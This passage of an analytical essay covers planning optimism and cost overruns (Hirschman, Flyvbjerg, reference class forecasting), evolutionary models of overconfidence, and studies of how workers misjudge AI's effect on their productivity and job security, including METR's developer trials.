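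The average project cost 39% more than planned and brought 10% less benefit. By Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's measure, unexpected benefits outweighed unexpected costs in 22% of projects. One of these was Denmark's Great Belt bridge, which cost 45% more than planned but brought 90% more benefit. Planners also didn't seem to learn the way Hirschman had hoped. Across 1,271 projects that opened between 1927 and 2011, cost overruns showed no significant trend.

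The 22% figure is an imperfect measure of how often the hiding hand helps. In the example of the dam, costs rose by 50% and benefits by 42%, so Flyvbjerg and Sunstein would count it against Hirschman, although the extra benefits exactly offset the extra costs. They would count a project in his favour if it came in under budget and met its benefit forecast, although its managers had no unexpected costs to make up for. The averages are stronger evidence against Hirschman, because benefits fell short in all eight types of project, so in the average case there was nothing to offset the extra cost.

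### What Hirschman's defenders say

Flyvbjerg's critics largely accept that Hirschman's 11 projects were too few to support a general principle. Flyvbjerg (2016) adds in *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* that Hirschman privately admitted wanting to emphasise unexpected successes, which is the same mistake as studying only famous founders.

The researchers Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui accused Flyvbjerg of cherry-picking data in his earlier study of costs. He says he included every project he knew of that had usable figures, and that he rejected about a quarter of the cost data and half of the benefit data as unreliable. He thinks the missing projects probably did worse, since badly run projects often don't release their figures. That is plausible, but it is hard to be sure when so many benefit figures are missing.

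*Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance* (Ika, 2018) responded with 161 other World Bank projects, and found the hiding hand about four times as often as the planning fallacy (13% against 3%). Project supervisors had rated their own projects from memory from 1 to 7, and Ika counted any score of 4 or more as a success. *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (Flyvbjerg, 2018) points out that random answers would produce more successes than failures by this measure. Supervisors also have reasons to remember their projects as better than they were. These ratings are much weaker evidence than records of costs and passengers.

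Ika's objection to measuring benefits is better. A solution to an unforeseen problem may take years to pay off, and Flyvbjerg and Sunstein mostly used the first year. They reply that projects with a disappointing first year tend to disappoint later as well. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins (2023), in *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects*, valued 40 years of electricity from each of 43 dams:

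- Fourteen dams (33%) went more than 10% over budget but were still worth more than they cost, by $11.3 billion in total.
- Nine dams (21%) went over budget and were worth less than they cost, by $2.3 billion in total.
- The other 20 kept roughly to their budgets, and all but two of them were worth building.

Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins count the first group as cases of the hiding hand. But a dam can remain worthwhile despite an overrun because its planners expected large benefits from the start. By their figures for individual dams, only seven of those 14 had benefits that exceeded the forecast by a larger proportion than costs did. They also value a dam's electricity at what it would have cost to generate from fossil fuels, so a rise in fuel prices could produce an unexpected benefit without any creativity from the managers.

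Even so, their results cast some doubt on the first-year figures. By Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's measure, benefits exceeded costs for at least 16 of the 43 dams (37%), compared with 18% of the dams in their own sample. Part of the difference may arise because the World Bank assesses its projects more carefully than most funders do.

Hirschman's defenders also want to count wider effects. During long delays to the San Lorenzo irrigation project in Peru, officials turned it into a model of small family farms that other regions could copy. This is a spillover like those from a founder's failed experiment. Flyvbjerg replies by citing a review of transport projects in which the economist Roger Vickerman found that wider benefits, where they exist, typically add 10–20% to a project's benefits. Adding 20% to the average benefit would bring it slightly above the forecast, but the gain would be far too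 small to offset the extra cost. Vickerman's figure may not apply to a project that changes how a country farms.

The remaining dispute is about what Hirschman meant. Lepenies (2018), in *Statistical Tests as a Hindrance to Understanding*, argues that he was describing an unconscious habit of project managers, and that Flyvbjerg's method is at fault. Graham Room, in *The Hiding Hand* (2018), concedes that Hirschman did not argue his case well, but thinks much of his approach is still valuable. Sunstein told Flyvbjerg in 2015 that he saw the hiding hand as a mechanism, not a testable hypothesis.

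Flyvbjerg answers that Hirschman called his idea a general principle and wrote that people "typically" behave this way. But in the sentence Flyvbjerg quotes, "typically" refers to people taking on tasks that look easier than they are. In the 1967 essay, Hirschman says only that they then "sometimes even succeed". The evidence supports both of these claims, but not the stronger claim that ignorance is good for projects in general, which a politician would need to justify starting work on a budget that is too low.

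### Honest optimism and deliberate understatement

Some promoters know that their estimates are too low. When a new transport terminal in San Francisco went about $300 million over budget, the city's former mayor Willie Brown wrote that everyone had always known the first estimate was far below the real cost, and that in civic projects "the first budget is really just a down payment". *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) calls this strategic misrepresentation and distinguishes it from optimism bias.

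Hirschman also noted that promoters after the Second World War presented river schemes in Brazil, Mexico, Colombia, Iran and India as copies of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a famous American dam programme, to make the schemes sound safe. He called this "pseudo-imitation".

The size of an overrun doesn't show which explanation is correct, since both would lead to underestimated costs and overestimated benefits. The students in Buehler and colleagues' experiment had not learned from their own experience even though they had no funding to win, so planners' lack of improvement over 80 years need not mean that they don't want to improve. In another of the Buehler studies, students were just as optimistic when they knew that the researchers would check their predictions. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein suspect that the two causes often blend, because people who want a project to go ahead can come to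 believe their own sales pitch.

Competition can also produce overruns without bias or deceit. Suppose five cities each plan a tram that will cost £100 million, and their honest estimates range from £80 million to £120 million. A ministry that funds the cheapest proposal will choose the one at £80 million, which will cost 25% more than estimated, even though the five estimates were right on average.

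Better information, such as what similar projects have cost, can help an honest optimist, but it does little to stop a promoter who already knows the real cost and is hiding it. To counter deception, Flyvbjerg and Sunstein propose rewarding accurate forecasters and penalising inaccurate ones, keeping the analysis separate from politics, and having outsiders check it.

### Reference class forecasting

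The usual correction for optimism is reference class forecasting, which applies Kahneman and Tversky's idea to budgets. Planners set aside the details of their own project and look at the record of similar ones. Flyvbjerg's *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) illustrates the method with British railways:

1. **Choose the class.** The planners find completed projects of the same kind. The class has to be large enough to show a pattern and similar enough to be relevant, which is difficult for something with few predecessors, such as a new kind of AI system.
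2. **Obtain the distribution.** For each past project, they compare the final cost with the estimate. In the figures that Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI prepared for the UK Department for Transport in 2004, about half of the rail projects overran by more than 40%, and about one in ten by more than 68%.
3. **Set the uplift.** The planners decide what chance of an overrun they can accept, and add the matching percentage to their estimate.

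For a railway that its promoters expect to cost £4 billion, the results are:

| Accepted chance of an overrun | Uplift | Added to the estimate | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | £1.6 billion | £5.6 billion |
| 10% | 68% | £2.7 billion | £6.7 billion |

A government that pays for dozens of railways might accept a 50% risk of going over budget on each, since some will cost less than budgeted, while a city building its only line might prefer 10%. The method corrects overprecision as well as optimism, because it replaces the planners' narrow range of possible costs with the much wider range seen in past projects.

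British transport and Treasury guidance came to require such uplifts. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), by Flyvbjerg and two colleagues, describes how an independent review applied them to a proposed tram in Edinburgh. The promoters had added 25% for contingencies and optimism to a base cost of £255 million, for a total of about £319 million. Using the 40% uplift for rail instead raised the total to £357 million. The review led officials to re-evaluate the proposal.

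Planners may also adjust the uplift if their project is more or less risky than others in its class. This can reintroduce optimism bias, since almost every team can think of reasons why its own project is safer. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) therefore warns against lowering an uplift without objective evidence. Promoters can also defeat the method by cutting their base estimate to offset the uplift they expect, so it works against deception only if someone independent also checks that estimate.

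### Whether the method improves forecasts

Flyvbjerg and his colleagues say that reference class forecasting produces more accurate forecasts. It should correct the average error if future projects resemble past ones. For example, if railways have typically cost 40% more than their promoters estimated, adding 40% should bring the typical budget close to the real cost. Buehler and colleagues' tutorial experiment suggests that the method may correct only the average. Raising every railway's estimate by the same percentage doesn't help identify which one will go badly wrong.

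The long record of overruns can't show whether the uplifts work, because it ends in 2011 and few large projects planned under the British guidance could have opened by then. A fair test would compare projects approved before and after a government adopted the uplifts. It would also need to include their final costs, because managers with a bigger budget may spend it all. Forecasts would then look more accurate even though the public paid more.

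Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins object that planners who raise cost estimates to allow for overruns, but leave benefit estimates alone, will abandon many projects worth building. Suppose a dam has an estimated cost of £100 million and estimated benefits of £150 million. The dams in Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's sample cost 96% more than planned on average, so planners who add that overrun get a cost of £196 million and refuse the dam. That is a mistake if benefits usually turn out 50% higher than forecast, because they would then be £225 million, but it is the right decision if benefits usually fall 11% short, as they did in that sample, because they would then be about £134 million.

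Planners can avoid this problem by using a reference class for benefits as well as costs. This would also answer much of Hirschman's worry that people who saw the difficulties clearly would be discouraged because they couldn't foresee their own solutions. The results of past projects already reflect the solutions their managers found, so planners can allow for ingenuity without having to predict what form it will take.

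## Whether overconfidence helps people compete and perform

Planners who are overconfident about a project often lose money on it, but overconfidence may help competitors, because prizes tend to go to people willing to fight for them. There is a good theoretical argument that overconfidence can win contests, though this doesn't mean that anyone but the winner benefits. Confidence might also improve performance by making people try harder, but experiments suggest that optimism improves performance much less than people expect.

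### A contest over a prize

*The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) models a contest between two people for a prize worth r, such as territory. Each person decides whether to claim it.

- If neither claims it, both get nothing.
- If only one claims it, that person gets r.
- If both claim it, they fight. Each pays a cost c, and the stronger one takes the prize. The winner therefore gets r − c and the loser gets −c.

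People claim the prize if they think they are stronger than their rival. They misjudge the rival's strength by an amount ε, and are equally likely to put it too high or too low. Overconfident people also add an amount k to their own strength. A person therefore claims the prize if

own strength + k > rival's strength ± ε

An accurate person has a k of zero, and an underconfident person has a negative k.

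Suppose the prize is worth 2, fighting reduces a person's payoff by 1, and both ε and an overconfident person's k are 1. Ann's strength is 0.5 and Ben's is 0. Ann overestimates Ben's strength as 1. Ben underestimates Ann's strength, so he claims the prize.

- If Ann sees her own strength accurately, she thinks she is weaker (0.5 against 1) and stays out. Ben gets 2 and she gets nothing.
- If she is overconfident, she puts her own strength at 1.5 and claims the prize. She wins the fight, because she really is stronger. She gets 1 and Ben loses 1.

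Here Ann's overconfidence cancels out her mistake about Ben, but it could also hurt her. If Ben's strength were 2 and she put it at 1, she would start a fight she was sure to lose.

Johnson and Fowler assumed that successful types become more common, because they have more offspring or because others copy them. Which types spread depends on how much the prize is worth compared with the cost of a fight:

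| Value of prize ÷ cost of fight | Populations that can last |
|---|---|
| Above 1.5 | Everyone is overconfident, by exactly ε |
| Between 0.33 and 1.5 | A mix of overconfident and underconfident people, or accurate people only if ε is small enough |
| Below 0.33 | Everyone is underconfident, or, with moderate uncertainty, a mix of accurate and very underconfident people |

In a second version, the errors follow a bell curve. Overconfidence then wins whenever the prize is worth more than about 0.7 times what a person loses by fighting, and underconfidence wins below that. Accurate people last only if the prize and the loss are exactly balanced. Overconfidence spreads even more easily if winners lose little in a fight. But too much of it stops helping, because people who always claim the prize also fight rivals who are obviously stronger.

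The best amount of bias grows with ε, the uncertainty about a rival's strength. Johnson and Fowler therefore expect the most overconfidence where people know least about their rivals or circumstances, such as in international relations and new technologies. This would include competition between AI companies.

### What the winner takes from others

In the model, success means getting more than one's rivals, which is different from making people better off overall. The next table gives the average payoffs under Johnson and Fowler's rules, using the same numbers as before and assuming that differences in strength follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

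| Pair | First person's average payoff | Second person's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both accurate | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| First overconfident, second accurate | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Both overconfident | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The two people face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by being overconfident, whether or not the other is. But when both are overconfident, both do worse than if both had been accurate, because they fight in 48% of encounters instead of 17%.

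Overconfidence can raise the total payoff in the model if the prize is valuable enough. Two people who judge their own strength accurately sometimes overestimate each other and both stay out, so nobody claims the prize in 17% of their encounters. When both are overconfident, someone always claims it. With errors of this size, that advantage outweighs the extra fighting once the prize is worth about 3.6 times the loss from a fight. Outside the model, though, land or customers that nobody claims today can usually be claimed later.

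Nobody in the model creates anything, either. The prize already exists and has the same value whoever takes it, whereas an overconfident chief executive might start a research project that a cautious one might not. So the model may help explain why overconfidence is common, but it isn't evidence that overconfidence drives progress.

### Boldness without a false belief

It is also unclear whether the model explains overconfidence or only boldness. When Ann is overconfident, she claims the prize if Ben looks less than 1 stronger than she really is. She could follow the same rule while knowing her own strength, and she might have good reasons to, such as wanting the prize badly or knowing that her impression of Ben is unreliable and that he may back down.

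Johnson and Fowler accept that people with the right attitude to risk would behave as if they were overconfident. They argue that evolution may have favoured overconfidence because it is simpler than working out the expected result of each fight. But Ann's alternative rule is just as simple and requires no false belief.

Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues argue in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases* that explanations based on overestimating one's chances in a conflict are still incomplete. They distinguish biases in what people believe from biases in the results of their decisions. Behaviour that looks biased may also serve an animal well. For example, Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013) point out that natural selection can favour taking whatever risks it takes to avoid starvation, even if those risks don't bring in the most food on average.

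Many biologists and psychologists think that evolution favours the less harmful of two errors. An animal that wrongly treats good food as poisonous misses a meal, but eating poisonous food may kill it. In *The Evolution of Misbelief*, McKay and Dennett (2009) reply that the animal only needs to act cautiously and need not believe that the food is poisonous. People look before crossing a quiet road even when they are almost certain that no car is coming. If they had to bet their lives on whether the road was clear, they might well bet that it was.

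McKay and Dennett also distinguish a useful system from the individual errors it makes. A smoke detector that sometimes goes off by mistake is better than one that misses fires, but the false alarms themselves do no good. Similarly, a tendency to be too hopeful might serve people well even if most of the false hopes it produced were useless. After reviewing delusions, religion and self-deception, they concluded that people's flattering beliefs about themselves and those they love were the only good candidate for false beliefs that evolution favoured for their own sake.

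In a commentary published with their article, the philosopher Keith Frankish doubted even this. People sometimes treat a claim as true for practical reasons, as a lawyer may have to treat a client as innocent. Frankish suggested asking people to rate their own abilities and offering them increasing rewards for accuracy. Anyone whose ratings became more modest as the rewards grew had probably never fully believed the higher ones. Some people may behave this way, since much of the apparent overconfidence in Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli's quiz experiment seemed to come from people liking to bet on themselves.

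### Whether optimism improves performance

A false belief could still be worth having if it made people perform better. Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015), in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, tested whether optimism improves performance as much as people think. In one experiment, 102 people practised guessing strangers' ages from photographs. The researchers then chose at random whether to tell each person that they would probably get 70% or 30% right on the real test. Another 48 people read about this procedure and predicted how well each group would do, with a chance to win money for accuracy.

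Later experiments used maths questions and *Where's Waldo?* puzzles, in which people search a crowded picture for a hidden character and can give up whenever they like.

| Task | More optimistic group | Less optimistic group | Difference that others predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing ages | 42.7% right | 39.4% right | 14.2 points |
| Maths, online | 45.3% right | 44.0% right | 12.4 points |
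| Maths, students in person | 54.4% right | 54.0% right | 28.9 points |
| Waldo puzzles solved, out of 12 | 5.57 | 5.29 | 2.06 |
| Minutes spent on Waldo puzzles | 15.0 | 12.4 | 1.6 |

Optimism made people persist for about a fifth longer on the puzzles, which was the only statistically significant difference between the two groups. They found only 5% more Waldos, and that may have been luck. In another maths experiment, the more optimistic group scored lower (38% against 45%), probably because the other group happened to be better at maths.

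These experiments are a useful test of overconfidence because they compare people who greatly overestimated themselves with people who judged themselves fairly accurately. In the age-guessing test, the more optimistic group expected to get 66% right and got 43%, while the less optimistic group expected 44% and got 39%. The pattern in the online maths test was similar. People who overestimated themselves by more than 20 percentage points had no clear advantage over the others. The samples were too small to rule out a benefit of a few points, but large enough to rule out benefits as big as people predicted.

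People may expect so much from optimism because optimists often succeed. A student who is good at maths will usually expect a good mark and get one, and an observer may wrongly attribute some of that success to her optimism instead of her ability. In the last experiment, nine students predicted other people's maths scores from facts such as their age, their practice score and how hard they had found the test, but still gave too much weight to optimism.

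Tenney and colleagues do not rule out that optimism can help. Their tests were short and included only people who had already agreed to take part, whereas outside the laboratory a pessimist may never apply for the job or start the course. Persistence should also matter more in work that depends mainly on effort. Its value depends on the task. For example, the persistence of inventors whose assessors had advised them to stop was mostly wasted.

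### Whether people recommend optimism to others

In 2008, the psychologists David Armor, Cade Massey and Aaron Sackett found that people thought it was better to be optimistic than accurate. The experiments by Tenney and colleagues suggest that this preference depends on what the optimism is for. The researchers asked 80 people about characters such as Jane, who had invested in a new business and had a 65% chance of success. If a character needed motivation to work hard, people said on average that she should overestimate her chances by about eight percentage points. If she had important decisions to make, they said she should overestimate them by about two points, a result that could have been due to chance.

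This distinction is reasonable but hard to apply. Jane can't easily believe 73% while she works and 65% while she does her accounts. She also has to keep deciding whether to continue the business, and that decision depends on the same belief that is supposed to motivate her.

The answers also depend on how researchers ask the question. Miller, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Do People Prescribe Optimism, Overoptimism, or Neither?*, gave similar stories to 663 American students in three studies. Students asked whether a character should be optimistic or pessimistic recommended mild optimism (+0.37 on a scale from −2 to +2, where 0 meant accurate). Those asked whether she should underestimate or overestimate her chances recommended a slight underestimate (−0.23).

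In the third study, each student answered both kinds of question. They recommended that the characters feel optimistic (+0.34) and underestimate their chances (−0.24). Of the 208 students, 151 recommended optimism together with either accuracy or an underestimate in at least one story. So most people don't seem to take "be optimistic" to mean "believe something false".

Tenney and colleagues did find that people recommended overestimates, even though the researchers asked for percentages. The results may differ because their characters could improve their chances by working hard, while the characters in the 2021 studies had little or no control over what happened. Miller and colleagues suggest that people may recommend caution in such cases to avoid disappointment.

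### Positive illusions and wellbeing

Optimism might be good for people even if it doesn't improve their results. In a well-known 1988 review, the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued that mentally healthy people tend to have three "positive illusions". They see themselves too favourably, exaggerate their control over events, and are unrealistically optimistic about the future. Taylor and Brown thought these illusions help people be happy, care about others and do productive work.

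In 1994, the psychologists Randall Colvin and Jack Block examined the argument and evidence for each illusion and concluded that neither supported Taylor and Brown's claim. A central problem was that many of the studies had no independent way to tell whether a person's flattering self-image was false. Surveys of drivers have the same weakness. A woman with close friends and a job she does well may be happy and may be correct to rate herself above average. Evidence that happy people think well of themselves therefore doesn't show that illusions make people happy.

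The best evidence that the illusions help people may be a 1994 study, cited by McKay and Dennett, of gay men who had been diagnosed with AIDS about a year earlier, when no treatment could save them for long. Men who realistically accepted that they would die typically died nine months sooner than those who did not. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, time since diagnosis, number of symptoms and how healthy the men said they felt. But the researchers could not assign men to accept or deny their illness, so some of those who accepted it may have sensed a decline that the other measures did not capture.

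McKay and Dennett's critics were not persuaded. Wilson and Lynn (2010) agree that false beliefs are often useful, but think that positive illusions are a weak example. The philosopher Ruth Millikan, in *It is likely misbelief never has a function* (2010), also questions whether they qualify as useful false beliefs. Owen Flanagan thinks many supposed illusions are really hopes, and cites Muhammad Ali's boast before a fight that he would beat Joe Frazier. Ali may have been trying to unsettle Frazier rather than making a forecast. Flanagan proposes checking how quickly people give up a supposed illusion when faced with strong evidence against it. In *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief* (2009), McKay and Dennett replied that some of their critics were too attached to the assumption that false beliefs do harm.

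McKay and Dennett also concede that the benefits they describe don't come from the beliefs being false. In one study they cite, 86% of parents thought their own child had more good qualities than the average child, and those parents tended to be more satisfied with parenthood. A father who believes his daughter is unusually clever may enjoy raising her just as much if he is right.

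## How workers judge AI's effect on their own work

People who use AI at work have to judge how much faster it makes them, and many also wonder whether they will lose their job to it. Researchers can check the first judgement by timing people's work. The second is harder because researchers rarely follow up with the workers they survey to see who loses a job.

### A trial in which developers felt faster but were slower

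The best-known comparison of felt and measured speed comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 software developers who regularly worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. On average, the developers had five years of experience on their project, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. The trial used the AI tools of February to June 2025 and worked like this:

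1. Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as bugs to fix. The tasks took two hours on average.
2. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. If so, they could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help.
4. The developer did the task, usually while recording their screen, and reported how long it took.

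Without the coin flip, developers would have chosen when to use AI. If they had saved it for their hardest tasks, for example, AI would have seemed to slow them down even if it helped. They completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed.

The researchers also described the trial to outside experts, who forecast the result and could earn money for accuracy. The last column of the table applies each figure to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

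| Source of the figure | Effect of AI on time taken | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts | −39% | 61 |
| 54 machine learning experts | −38% | 62 |
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% | 76 |
| Developers, after the trial | −20% | 80 |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 |

The measured result is uncertain because the study had only 16 developers. The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data, runs from 2% slower to 39% slower. But even a 2% slowdown would contradict the developers' belief that AI had saved them a fifth of their time. The developers had also reported the times used to calculate the result, so their overall impression was inconsistent with their own records.

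They knew fairly well which tasks would take longest, but were wrong about how AI would affect the time those tasks took. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI, and 0.59 when they couldn't.

The forecasts made before the trial may not have been biased. Earlier experiments had found that AI made people 21% or 56% faster on artificial coding tasks, so some evidence supported a forecast of a large speedup. The experts overestimated AI's help by more than the developers did, although they weren't judging their own work, so flattering beliefs about oneself can't be the whole explanation. The developers' estimate after the trial is harder to defend. One likely reason they got it wrong is that they did each task only once, with or without AI, and had to imagine how long it would have taken the other way.

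### Why the developers were slower

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes and found some evidence for five. One was that the developers already knew their projects so well that AI had little to add. Two others were that the projects were large and complicated, and that much of the knowledge needed to work on them wasn't written down where an AI system could find it. A fourth was that the AI's output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and in recordings of tasks where AI was allowed, they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its work.

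The fifth cause was over-optimism. The developers were free to stop using AI, so anyone who noticed it was slowing them down could have worked without it. If they kept using it because they thought it was helping, their mistake slowed them down. Some may also have accepted a slower pace because working with AI took less effort. The researchers acknowledge that the trial was too small to test each cause separately.

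One participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he held back important or daunting tasks because he didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. He also left out large, open-ended work where AI might have helped more. So the slowdown may not have applied to everything the developers did with AI, even in early 2025.

### Newer tools and a less reliable trial

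The earlier slowdown no longer holds. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

| Group | Effect of AI on time taken | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
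| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both results from the second trial point to a speedup, though both intervals include a small slowdown. The real speedup was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they were holding back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR (2026) had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

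A study can greatly underestimate the time AI saves if developers withhold tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts half of them to four hours each and makes no difference to the rest, so the total falls from 1,000 hours to 700, a saving of 30%. If the developer withholds 40 of the 50 tasks that AI speeds up, the researchers measure a fall from 600 hours to 540, a saving of only 10%.

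Developers also found it hard to say how long a task took when they worked on something else while an AI agent (a system that carries out a series of steps by itself) was running. METR called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change, but thought developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. In a progress report, METR (2026) wrote that more recent models seemed to speed developers up materially. The length of software task that AI can complete, which METR also measures, has grown many times over since the first trial.

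Data from companies also point to a speedup, at least in writing code. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, and found that both assistants and agents raised coding productivity. But the firms' software output rose by less. With agents, people took longer to review code and sent more of it back for changes. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) followed employees at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and found that each person's output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Anthropic has an interest in that result, and its staff are unusually skilled at using AI.

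The same contrast between doing more and finishing more appears in a randomised trial outside software. In Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), researchers gave 400 social scientists two months of free access to Claude Code, a coding agent. Over six months, they started 14% more data-based projects than a control group but didn't submit or post more papers. Six months is a short time to write a paper. The two groups' use of AI also differed only modestly (42% against 35% used it for analysis), so the trial probably understates the tool's effect on regular users.

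### Feeling faster and producing more

People can be right that AI makes them faster at a task but wrong about how much more they achieve. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked about speed and value separately. The median worker reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times as high with AI, depending on how the question was worded.

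Both answers can be correct. Suppose a researcher spends four days of the week on her usual work, which AI doesn't help with. On the fifth day, she uses AI to build a data dashboard that would otherwise have taken her 11 days. She has done 15 days' work in five, so she is three times as fast. But if the dashboard is worth no more to her project than an ordinary day's work, she has produced no more value than she would have without AI.

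Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven people said on at least two questions that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. METR could look at published work by two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial, though they may have overreacted to it. The sample is also a weak guide to workers in general, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

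Workers in the survey recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the period the first trial covered. The survey and the trial involved different people doing different work, so their results don't contradict each other. But the workers' recollection isn't good evidence of a gain, because the developers in the trial felt a similar benefit from AI even though they worked more slowly with it.

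Workers' overestimates of how much AI helps them can affect people who don't use the tools. AI companies have used staff surveys to track how much AI speeds up their research, and a manager who believes an inflated figure may set impossible deadlines. METR suggests asking managers or productivity specialists instead of relying on each worker's impression.

Lowering every self-reported gain would also be a mistake. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people underestimated how much GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, had helped them. METR knows of only one study, its own first trial, that compared survey answers with experimental results for the same people on the same measure, so nobody can say how large the usual error is.

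### Judging one's own answers when using AI

Another way to test people's judgement is to ask them how many questions they think they got right. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which people used AI to answer questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They scored about three points higher than a benchmark, but overestimated their own scores by about four points.

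Without AI, people with the lowest scores usually overestimate themselves most (the Dunning–Kruger effect). In this experiment, that pattern weakened or disappeared. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* suggests that people normally judge their ability partly by the quality of what they produce, and that this stops working when a beginner can produce an expert's answer with AI. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't prove that AI caused the overestimates. Moore and Healy's participants, who had no AI, also overestimated their scores on hard quizzes.

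*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a larger experiment, found the opposite error. Its 704 participants, in five groups, predicted their scores on a final test and could be wrong by at most six questions in either direction. All five groups predicted too low. People who had worked without AI underestimated their scores by an average of 0.93 questions, and those who had used an ordinary AI assistant by 0.53, but the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.22). People in these two groups also tended to be more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, to about the same degree.

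Difficulty might explain why people erred in opposite directions on the two tests, as it did in Moore and Healy's quizzes. Either way, the two experiments don't support a general rule that AI makes people overrate themselves.

Overconfidence may be more dangerous where people can't easily see their mistakes. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) cites an older experiment in which people with AI assistance wrote less secure code but felt more confident. A security flaw may do no harm until somebody attacks the program, and then it harms users as well as the author. People may also fail to notice what they haven't learned. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 52 developers in which AI assistance lowered scores on a comprehension test, except among those who used it to get explanations instead of handing over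 the work. A developer who judges her understanding by whether the program runs could easily overestimate it.

### Workers who expect layoffs but feel safe themselves

Surveys about jobs seem to show a much clearer bias. The Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, which Anat Bracha and two colleagues published in September 2026, used a December 2025 survey of American household heads. Only 10% of workers worried about losing their own job to AI, but 60% expected AI to cause layoffs or reduce the number of workers in their industry.

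Other surveys have found gaps in the same direction. Digital Watch's *Most workers see AI risk but not for themselves* reports a 2025 poll of more than 4,500 adults in four countries by YouGov and the training company Udemy. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, asked people in the United States and Germany about digital technology and automation more broadly.

| Survey | Worry about others | Worry about oneself |
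|---|---|---|
| Boston Fed, US | 60% expect layoffs or fewer workers in their industry | 10% fear losing their job |
| YouGov and Udemy, US | 72% worry about the economy | 47% worry about their job |
| YouGov and Udemy, UK | 70% worry about the economy | 39% worry about their job |
| Arntz and colleagues, US and Germany | A majority see a major threat to overall employment | A quarter worry about their own prospects |

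The share of Americans who worry about their own job is nearly five times as high in the YouGov poll as in the Boston Fed's survey, probably mostly because the researchers worded their questions differently. The Boston Fed counted people who chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of agreement with "I am worried that I will lose my job due to AI". People can worry about AI's effects on their occupation without worrying that they will lose their job, and they can worry about the economy without expecting anyone to be laid off.

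In the Boston Fed's survey, workers' fears varied with their circumstances, which suggests they were not simply refusing to think about the danger. Only 3% of workers in trade, manufacturing and transport were worried about their own jobs, compared with 23% in consumer services. The overall share had roughly doubled from 5% a year earlier, though the panel rotates, so the two surveys may not have asked the same people.

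Fear also varied with whether workers thought AI had made them more productive. After adjusting for income, age, industry and other characteristics, the researchers estimated that 21% of workers who were neutral on this question feared for their jobs, compared with about 6% of those who felt strongly that AI had made them more productive and about 6% of those who felt strongly that it hadn't. Workers who felt more productive might be right that they are now more valuable, or they might be overestimating their gains as METR's developers did. Similarly, Anthropic (2026) found in its June Economic Index report that people who delegated most to Claude expected AI to take over more of their tasks, but were the most optimistic about their own pay and job security.

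People can expect AI to become very capable without expecting it to do their job. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 39% of American adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Only 5% of workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with over half of Anthropic's staff. Some of the difference may come from denial or hype, but a nurse also does more physical work that a computer can't do than a programmer does.

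### Why the gap is no proof of bias

Suppose an industry employs 1,000 people and will lay off 100 of them next year, and everybody knows this. All 1,000 workers should then say that they expect layoffs. What they should say about themselves depends on what else they know:

- If nobody knows who will go, each worker has a 10% chance of losing their job. They might all sensibly say that they don't expect to lose it.
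- If the company has announced that it will close one department of 100 people, those 100 should expect to lose their jobs and the other 900 should not.

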